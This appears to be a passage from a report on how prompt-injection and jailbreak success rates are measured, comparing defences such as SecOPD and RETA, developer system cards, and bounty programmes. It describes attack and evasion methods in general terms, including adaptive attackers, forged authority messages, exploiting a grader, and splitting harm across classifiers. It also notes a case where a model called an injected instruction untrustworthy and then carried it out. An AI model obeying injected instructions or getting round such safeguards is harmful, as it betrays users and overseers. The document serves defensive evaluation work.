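*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how often automated judges are wrong. The researchers attacked four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and collected 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful. The researchers then tried four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

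The sample makes judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it contains only replies that had already misled one judge or were really harmful. It leaves out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But these difficult replies are the ones that determine a reported success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes the correction

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

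where precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. If a judge reports a 40% success rate and a quarter of its positive verdicts are right, the corrected rate is 10%.

A judge's false positives accumulate over many tries, and an attack that uses the judge's score as feedback may end up fooling the judge instead of the model. Both problems tend to inflate the measured success of adaptive attacks, so they could explain part of the gap between static and adaptive results.

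They probably don't explain much of it in the studies described here. AgentDojo checks the model's actions, and Jain and colleagues mostly used fixed rules, such as whether a reply contained the password. Franco's results depend more on judges, because he counted a success when at least four of five models from different companies agreed. Requiring all five to agree would cut the combined rate for the search and the rewording from 8.2% to 4.1% for Fable 5.1, and from 2.7% to 0.8% for Fable 5. The rates depend heavily on the rule, though Fable 5.1's is higher under both.

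### Two defences that did better

Two defences from 2026 have kept adaptive attackers below 10%. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, start from a weakness in earlier training methods. If a model answers the user's question and then obeys a hidden instruction, a single score for the whole response doesn't tell it which part was wrong. SecOPD scores every token separately. The model in training reads a document containing an injection and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same document without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal is

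token score = log(probability from the frozen copy) − log(probability from the model in training)

Suppose the model in training gives a 50% probability to a token that begins a response obeying the injection, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1%. The score is about −6.2 with natural logarithms, so training makes that token less likely. A token that belongs to the real answer is about equally likely under both models, so it scores close to zero.

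Peng and colleagues tested four versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B. They trained their adaptive attacker, a language model called PISmith, separately against each version and allowed it ten tries per goal. The table shows the share of goals achieved. GRPO is a training method that gives each response a single score.

| Defence | Static attacks, text tasks | PISmith, text tasks | Static attack, AgentDojo |
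|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

SecOPD did this while matching the undefended model's average score of 88.1% on seven tests of usefulness. GRPO averaged 83.1%.

He et al. developed the other defence, RETA. They first train an attacker against an undefended model, rewarding the attacker for succeeding and for using strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover. They then train the defended model on the successful attacks. Before each action, the defended model has to write down whether anything it has read contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the action follows from the user's request alone. It earns rewards for ignoring the injection, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly.

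Six adaptive attacks succeeded on an average of 2.9% of goals against RETA on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. The most effective, a search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded on 7.5% and 5.0%. Leaving out parts of the training weakened the defence. On Qwen3-4B, the same search succeeded on 50% of goals when the training used only static attacks, and on 17.5% when it used the varied attacks but not the full reasoning and reward scheme.

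### What a new attacker might do to them

The evidence for RETA is thin. The 7.5% is 3 successes on 40 goals, so the 95% upper bound is about 18%. The attacks may also have been weak. He and colleagues chose goals on which the undefended model was vulnerable, but their search achieved only 57.5% of them on undefended Qwen3-4B. Nasr and colleagues' search achieved 100% on two larger undefended models. Part of the difference may be that a small model often fails to complete any task, including the attacker's. The results for Meta SecAlign are another reason for doubt. The six attacks had an average success rate of 12.5% against it on Qwen3-4B, but PISmith succeeded on 94% of goals against a version of it on a larger model.

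SecOPD faced a stronger attacker on more goals (1,024), but only on text tasks. Its 4.7% rate on AgentDojo comes from a static attack. Meta SecAlign had almost the same rate there, and Nasr and colleagues broke a different version of Meta SecAlign on 96% of AgentDojo goals. An adaptive attack on SecOPD in tool use would therefore be the obvious next test. Ten tries per goal is also a small budget.

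The training that worked for image classifiers generated new attacks against the defended system as it learned. Neither SecOPD nor RETA does this. SecOPD's training attacks are simple and fixed, and most insert an instruction at the beginning or end of a document. RETA's come from an attacker that adapted to the undefended model. Even a defence trained to withstand adaptive attacks can fail. Data Sentinel was trained this way, and its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case.

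An attacker who studied RETA would probably start with its known failures. In some of the successful attacks, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. The tests by He and colleagues did not include attacks that extend over several conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may break SecOPD. Still, PISmith trained specifically against SecOPD and achieved 9% of its goals, while the same procedure achieved 94% against Meta SecAlign. That is progress against a strong attack, even if a better attack later raises the 9%.

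### Do static scores at least rank defences?

A buyer might accept that static rates are too low and still use them to choose between defences. This would work if adaptive attacks raised every rate without changing the order. He and colleagues tested eight defences and an undefended model under both kinds of attack. These are the average success rates on Qwen3-4B, by goals:

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
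|---|---|---|
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |

PIGuard is second best under static attack and last under adaptive attack, where it did no better than no defence. The rank correlation between the static and adaptive columns, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.5. Excluding PIGuard raises it to about 0.9, so the static order is mostly right except that it ranks PIGuard far too high. On Llama 3.1 8B the correlation is lower, about 0.3 with PIGuard and 0.6 without it. A buyer who sees only the static column can't tell which defence is misranked, and the top four there are within one percentage point of each other.

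The ranking of defences can differ even between adaptive attacks. PIGuard was the most resistant of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 Mini, their static attack succeeded on 0% of goals with or without a defence, so it couldn't be used to rank them. The search attacker succeeded on 47% of goals with Spotlighting, 75% with no defence and 81% with Protect AI.

The choice of static test also matters in Peng and colleagues' results. On text tasks, the four versions of the model ranked in the same order under the static attacks as under PISmith. On AgentDojo, GRPO ranked first, with the static attack succeeding only 0.7% of the time, although PISmith achieved 61.2% of its goals against GRPO on text tasks. Static tests are thus a good basis for rejecting a defence that scores badly, but a weak one for choosing a defence that scores well.

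The safety ranking of two models can change when the requests change, even if the attacker doesn't adapt. Bhatti and Vaddina studied the effect of choosing the safer of two models on some categories of harmful request and then using it on others. On one benchmark, the chosen model gave harmful replies 4.5 percentage points more often than the better choice in hindsight. When the new requests came from the same categories as the old ones, the difference was only 0.3 points. The effect was large on only one of the seven collections they studied, and they could not predict which collections would show it.

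Models may also have opposite weaknesses that a single ranking doesn't show. In Jain and colleagues' larger follow-up tests, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret in 30 of 60 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3 of 60. When they forged a message from someone in authority, they failed in all 60 runs against Opus but succeeded 26 times against Gemini. In a further test, a short instruction to trust the original task over later additions stopped the forged messages but did nothing to protect the secret. Someone choosing between these two models would need to know which attack to expect.

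## System cards: what developers measure and report

Most people who choose a model can't attack it themselves first, so they rely on the attack success rates in its system card. Developers now publish many such rates, and a single card can list a rate of 0% for a model in one test and 79% for the same model in another.

### Prompt injection against Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares models on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the Opus 4.5 figures. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. In 28 scenarios, contestants tried to make models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. The benchmark reuses 1,130 of their attacks that transferred well from one model to another.

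| Model | Developer | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | – | 43.9% |

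One attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Attacks succeeded about 15 times as often on Sol as on Opus 5 with one attempt, but 10 times as often within 15, so how much safer Opus 5 looks depends on the number of attempts. As with Opus 4.5, Sol's rate rose more slowly than it would if attempts were independent (to 20% instead of 38%), so its failures are probably concentrated in certain scenarios. The same may be true of Opus 5. If the 28 scenarios count equally, its 2.0% rate within 15 attempts could mean a small risk in all of them, or a 56% risk in one and none in the other 27.

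The 1,130 attacks are a static set. They come from a contest held before Opus 5 existed, so nobody adapted them to that model, and "15 attempts" means 15 tries from a list. Anthropic treats Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not directly comparable, because contestants had attacked that model while writing the list. Citing Nasr and colleagues, Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", since a model may resist familiar patterns and still fall to new ones. This warning applies to Anthropic's own 2.0% figure too.

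Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include filters. Any resulting distortion in the ranking probably favours the competitors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses a larger version of the benchmark with 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. The larger set is probably harder, since Sol's rate was only 20.0% in Anthropic's card. Gray Swan also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Opus 5 had none. Opus 5 may well be more robust than Astra, but the two cards don't establish by how much.

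### Who attacks, how often, and with what switched on

The main attack tests in the two cards differ in almost every respect:

| Test | Attacks | Attempts per goal | Safeguards | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | static list from an earlier contest | up to 15 | off for Claude | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, coding | program trained against older models | 200 | off and on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's program |
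| Opus 5, graphical interface | program tuned to the test scenarios | 200 | off and on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's program |
| Opus 5, web browser | attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | off and on | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, static jailbreaks | fixed prompts written to break earlier GPT models | not stated | off | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | adaptive attackers | several budgets | off | OpenAI |
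| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection | automated attacker | average per query | not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | static list from earlier contests | up to 15 | on | Gray Swan |

Anthropic presents its coding, graphical-interface and browser tests as adaptive, but they adapt in different ways. The coding attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines search, reinforcement learning and advice from human attackers. Shade practised against older models in 40 scenarios and then attacked Opus 5 in the same 40. It therefore had more practice in those scenarios than a real attacker would, but it had developed its techniques on other models.

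The browser attacks were less adaptive. According to the Opus 4.8 card, professional red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7 in 129 web environments, and testers then tried them on other models. Opus 4.8's results without safeguards are identical in its own card and the Opus 5 card, so Opus 5 almost certainly faced the same attacks. They were a static set for Opus 5, although people had developed them adaptively. Jain and colleagues' experiment suggests how much this can matter, since attacks that had beaten one model worked in only 12% of trials on two others.

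With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood every browser attack in 129 test environments, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks like those tested. Anthropic does not describe anyone revising the attacks to get past those safeguards, which would be an attacker's natural next step.

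### One model, many numbers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, shows how widely the result can vary. These are the rates with extended reasoning:

| Opus 4.6 test | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, original attacker, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
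| Graphical interface, stronger attacker, safeguards on | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker in the graphical interface because Opus 4.5 had reached 0% against the old one. Opus 4.6 also scored 0% against the old attacker, and changing only the attacker moved its result to 78.6%, with the same type of interface and number of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, mistakenly described the jump from 0% in coding to 78.6% as the result of moving the "same attack" to a graphical interface.

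This casts doubt on the 0% in coding, where Opus 4.6 had not faced a stronger attacker. Shade's standard version later failed to find any successful attacks on Anthropic's newest models, so Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger coding attacker for the Opus 4.8 card. When the models used extended reasoning and had no safeguards, this attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 60.0% of scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 57.5% against Opus 4.8. With reasoning off, the rates were 92.5% and 95.0%. The new attacker had trained partly against Opus 4.6, but the table doesn't include that model. Its success rate was still 0% against Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, with reasoning on, so a zero doesn't always mean the attacker was too weak.

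The Opus 5 card compares Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on all three tests. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with extended reasoning, and in brackets the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt did:

| Setting | Safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | off | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) |
| Coding, 200 attempts | on | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
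| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | off | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | on | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser, 10 attempts | off | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Web browser, 10 attempts | on | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 is clearly better, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In coding without safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of more than 12, while the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. A company worried about a patient attacker would learn more from the scenario figure, 13 in 40, than from the 0.56% success rate per attempt, which is more informative if each attacker is expected to try once and move on.

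Some of these rates are very uncertain because the tests are small. With 14 scenarios, each scenario changes the rate by 7.1 percentage points, and one failure in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. Safeguards appear to make Opus 4.8 worse in the graphical interface, where 8 scenarios were broken with safeguards and 7 without. Anthropic traced the difference to one scenario in which none of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one did with them.

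Extended reasoning has no consistent effect either. With it, the number of scenarios in which attackers broke Opus 4.8 fell from 38 to 23 in coding but rose from 60 to 81 in the browser. On Gray Swan's older benchmark, it raised Opus 4.6's failure rate within 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic could not find out why, because Gray Swan does not share the scenarios or the model's replies. Withholding them does prevent developers from training on the test.

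Rankings change with the setting as well. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 card that the model had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 in the Gray Swan results published in the Opus 5 card. But in the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 environments against Mythos 5 and in only 9 against Sonnet 5. Someone who chose between the two for browsing by the benchmark alone would have picked the wrong model, at least for a product with no other protection.

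### What "safeguards on" means

In the coding and graphical-interface tests, Anthropic's safeguards are probes, small detectors that use the model's internal activity to flag injected instructions before the model acts on them. For the browser test in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past one check on what the model reads and another on what it does.

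With safeguards on, browser attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded in 5 of 129 environments (3.9%) with reasoning, according to its own system card. In the Opus 5 card, with auto mode, they succeeded in 1 environment. Without safeguards, the model scored the same in both cards, so the difference comes from the safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Cowork always runs the probes but not always auto mode, so a customer who reads "0 of 129" needs to check that auto mode is on.

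A safeguard can be better overall even if it lets more attacks through. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in 3 of 389 scenarios, up from 1, with reasoning off. However, the new safeguards raised false alarms 15 times less often in real use. That seems a good trade, but it would look like a step backwards to a reader who saw only the attack success rate. Anthropic makes a similar argument for Opus 4.8, which was slightly less robust than Opus 4.7 in coding with safeguards but, in Anthropic's view, balanced robustness and false positives better. It reports no false positive rate beside those coding results, so readers can't check that claim against them.

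Responses to direct requests also depend on the product around the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did better with the safety instructions Anthropic adds on claude.ai. A business that builds on the bare model doesn't get those instructions, though it can write its own.

### How OpenAI scores harmful requests and jailbreaks

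OpenAI tests how its models handle ordinary harmful requests with its Production Benchmarks, which it builds from difficult conversations with real users, particularly ones that its existing models handled badly. The score is the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's policies don't disallow, so a model can pass by giving safe, partial help as well as by refusing. OpenAI runs these tests without its separate filters to check whether the model behaves acceptably by itself. It cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic because it chose the conversations for their difficulty. It also plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both.

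OpenAI tests jailbreaks in two ways. The first is a static set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models told to break earlier GPT models. The score is the share of prompts that the model refuses. To check that Astra hasn't just learned the style of its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training.

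The other test uses adaptive attackers, which converse with the model and change strategy based on its answers. Each attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score is 100% minus the attacker's success rate within n attempts, so this test is the more useful of the two for judging the risk from a persistent attacker. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

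Static sets of this kind exaggerate progress because the tester selected prompts that break the older models. Suppose two models each withstand 90% of jailbreaks but fail independently. A tester writes 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that break the older model. The newer model will withstand about 90 of those and the older model none, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected lower scores from its earlier models for this reason. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Selection may explain some of that gap if OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way.

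Anthropic's browser test has the same bias, because the red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. The attacks succeeded on 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. But in both the coding and the graphical-interface tests, attempts succeeded more often against Opus 4.8.

### The GPT-5.6 models in two different orders

OpenAI tests prompt injection with GPT-Red, an attacker model that it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results for the three GPT-5.6 models from an August update to their card. Attacks hidden in material that the model reads succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. "Direct" attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded on about 0.05% of attempts against Sol. (By Nasr and colleagues'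 distinction, these are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injections.)

In OpenAI's test, Luna was the most robust of the three models against hidden instructions and Sol the least. The order is reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. The two tests differ in attacker, scenarios and number of attempts, and any of these could explain the reversal. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI's training against GPT-Red taught Luna to resist GPT-Red's attacks but not other people's. Checking this would require running both sets of attacks on all three models with the same number of attempts.

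OpenAI stated in the GPT-5.2 system card that its two prompt injection tests shared some data with the model's training, and so didn't measure how well the model would handle new attacks. High scores showed mainly that the training had worked on the examples it included.

### What a score above 99% is worth

GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also withstood 99.99% of the direct attacks. OpenAI calls the direct test saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish one model from the next. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests for the same reason.

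Developers should report such results as failure rates. A rise from 96.23% to 99.79% is only 3.6 percentage points, but it means the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Even 0.21% can matter for a program that reads many documents. If each malicious document had an independent 0.21% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of 500 succeeded.

A perfect score on a refusal benchmark can cover only a small set of prompts. Anthropic's election test has 300 prompts that break the company's rules, such as requests to spread false claims about voting, and 300 legitimate ones. Of the five recent Claude models with reported results, four scored 100% on the harmful prompts and the fifth, Fable 5, scored 99.33%, a difference of two prompts. The models refused at most 0.33% of the legitimate prompts, so they didn't get their scores by declining everything.

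For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic added a harder test of 12 scenarios, each run ten times, in which a simulated user gradually escalates over a conversation. The five models responded appropriately 88% to 93% of the time, and Opus 5 scored 91%. The other 9% of its responses were inappropriate but not necessarily seriously harmful, so that figure is not the rate at which Opus 5 helps to rig elections. Still, a reader who had seen only the 100% score would have had no reason to expect these inappropriate responses.

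A saturated test can still reveal a sudden regression, since a fall from 100% to 95% would be a clear warning that something in training had gone wrong. It can also limit how high the true failure rate could plausibly be, but only for requests similar to those it contains. For example, 300 refusals out of 300 put that rate below about 1%. It can't rank good models, and near the top of the scale a few mistakes by an automated judge may outnumber the real failures.

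Replacing a saturated test keeps the results informative but interrupts the trend. Anthropic has retired Gray Swan's older benchmark and replaced its coding, graphical-interface and browser attacks at different times, so a rise from 0% in one card to 57.5% in a later one is not by itself evidence that the models got worse. Tests that keep their name can also change. Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious coding requests according to its own card and 89.42% according to the Opus 5 card, and Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the test. Opus 5 refused 89.00%, which is 6.08 points below the older figure but only 0.42 points below the newer one. Anthropic and OpenAI rerun earlier models on the current version of a test for this reason, so readers should compare models only within a single card.

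### Developers that report less

xAI left open whether its 33% for Grok 4.20 on AgentDojo counts attempts or goals. Google's card for Gemini 3, now a generation old, gave relative changes in robustness but no absolute attack rates, according to VentureBeat. A reader who learns that attacks succeed half as often as before can't tell whether the rate fell from 60% to 30% or from 0.6% to 0.3%. For Meta, the 16.5% for Muse Spark is a competitor's measurement, made with whatever protections Meta's public service had at the time.

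Companies that disclose more also give critics more to quote. Anthropic's 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6 made news, while a company that publishes only relative changes gives journalists no such figure to report. Buyers who treat the lack of a bad number as a good sign therefore favor companies that disclose less.

### The case for and against testing your own model

Unlike outsiders, a developer can switch off the safeguards to see whether the model or the filter stopped an attack, and can run the same test on every release. SecureBio, the nonprofit that worked with xAI on its restricted queries, had this kind of access when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help in evading biological screening. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the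 model rarely refused these requests, although earlier models had refused them in the same configuration. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

All the versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests from the start. A test of the finished product would therefore have given a perfect score both before and after the repair, without showing that the refusals depended almost entirely on the classifiers. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little resistance from the model. Results with and without safeguards are both necessary, but usually only the developer, or a tester given special access, can test without them.

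A developer that tests its own model also chooses the attacker, the number of attempts and the scenarios, and any of these choices can improve the result without anyone cheating. If a team runs its usual attack program, no attack succeeds and it reports 0%, it has described its test accurately, but a reader may mistake the figure for a property of the model.

Anthropic's record is mixed, though better than one would expect given its incentives. It twice helped to produce stronger attackers after the old ones stopped working, and each time its published numbers got much worse. It also argues that its tests may overstate the danger, because real attackers don't know the exact scenario in advance and risk detection when they try 200 times. That is reasonable for coding, where Shade had practised on the same scenarios. But attackers who develop new techniques for a particular model and its safeguards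 have an advantage that Shade lacked, so on balance the tests could overstate or understate the danger. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic also let outsiders attack the model directly in a one-week bounty, but the equivalent for Opus 5 had not started when Anthropic published that model's card.

### What a card should state

To make an attack success rate interpretable, a card should give at least the following:

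- what the attacker searches over, what feedback it receives, and which model and safeguards it developed its attacks against
- the number of attempts per goal, and preferably the time and money they took
- the successes and totals, both by attempts and by goals
- the product or interface, whether extended reasoning was on, and results with safeguards both on and off
- who or what judged success, and how often that judge is wrong
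- how often the same configuration blocks harmless requests or fails at ordinary tasks
- whether the developer trained the model on the same scenarios or the same attacker
- who designed the test and who ran it

Developers can report all of this without publishing a working attack. Anthropic's system card comes close to doing so in its coding result for Opus 5. It describes the attack program and gives the number of attempts, the success rates by attempt and by scenario, and the results with and without probes. A buyer would still want to know how often the probes interrupt legitimate coding work, what 200 attempts cost, and how much better the program would do after practice runs against Opus 5 with the probes on.

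## Bug bounties and public attack contests

A developer can also pay strangers to attack its system. In a bug bounty, it offers a reward to anyone who finds a particular kind of failure. In an attack contest, many people attack the same targets for a share of the prizes. The attackers can revise their attacks after every reply, and the developer doesn't choose their methods. The result of a bounty is often a yes or no on whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, instead of a percentage.

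### One defence, measured both ways

Anthropic has tested a defence called Constitutional Classifiers with both an automated test and bounties. Its researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, the "constitution", and have a language model generate examples of each kind. They train safety classifiers on these examples. In the version that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, one classifier reads the user's messages and another reads the model's reply as it appears and can stop it midway.

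For the automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues had set the classifiers' cut-offs to block as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false refusals under a cap. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also stop universal jailbreaks.

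The private bounty had tested an earlier prototype. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, which later hosted a bounty for Claude Fable 5 as well. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. To win the full $15,000, a participant needed one technique that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and, for most of the program, let them revise a report once after feedback.

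Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial results.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have released it. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from the later system, which the participants never attacked, so the bounty result and that refusal figure describe different systems.

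Some participants found weaknesses outside the classifiers. The most successful reports mostly exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that scored well without being very useful. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. Anthropic did not count this as a classifier failure, but a real attacker would still have received the answers.

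### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chat interactions. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

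Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline, because the latter required feeding the model parts of the answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The block rate of over 95% did not predict this because it was an average over a static attack set. It remained accurate for that set after the challenge. In the earlier notation, the 4.4% is an estimate of S, while the challenge gives a lower bound on U(B), the success rate of the best single technique. With a budget of 3,700 hours of public effort, U was 100% on the eight questions.

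Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and patch the weakness.

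### The 2026 successor

Anthropic later rebuilt the original design around newer models and had people attack it again. The attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours of work each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that one classifier judged requests and another judged replies, so an attacker could make each look harmless by itself. Anthropic replaced the two with one classifier that reads the reply together with the request. To save money, it then added a first stage that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

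The table shows how each version performed against paid red-teamers. A high-risk break is a technique that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
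| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 (after 100 hours) | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. Anthropic emphasises that none of them found a universal jailbreak, but the final version also faced the fewest attempts. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none at all about 32% of the time. The zero is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The drop in high-risk breaks is only slightly stronger, since a system no better than the original would do this well about 12% of the time. (Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which flatters the evidence, because one person often makes thousands of related attempts.)

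The third row gives another reason for caution. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The saving in computing costs is clearer, since the final version adds roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the rebuilt original refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that drop did not come from the new design.

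### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks in biology since 2025. For ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5, it offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did this with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

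OpenAI did not say in that announcement whether anyone had won the earlier rewards. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications. OpenAI has good reason to keep a working prompt secret, but without knowing how many people won, outsiders can't tell why it doubled the reward. It may have done so because nobody had won, because too few skilled people had applied, or because someone had won and it wanted more reports.

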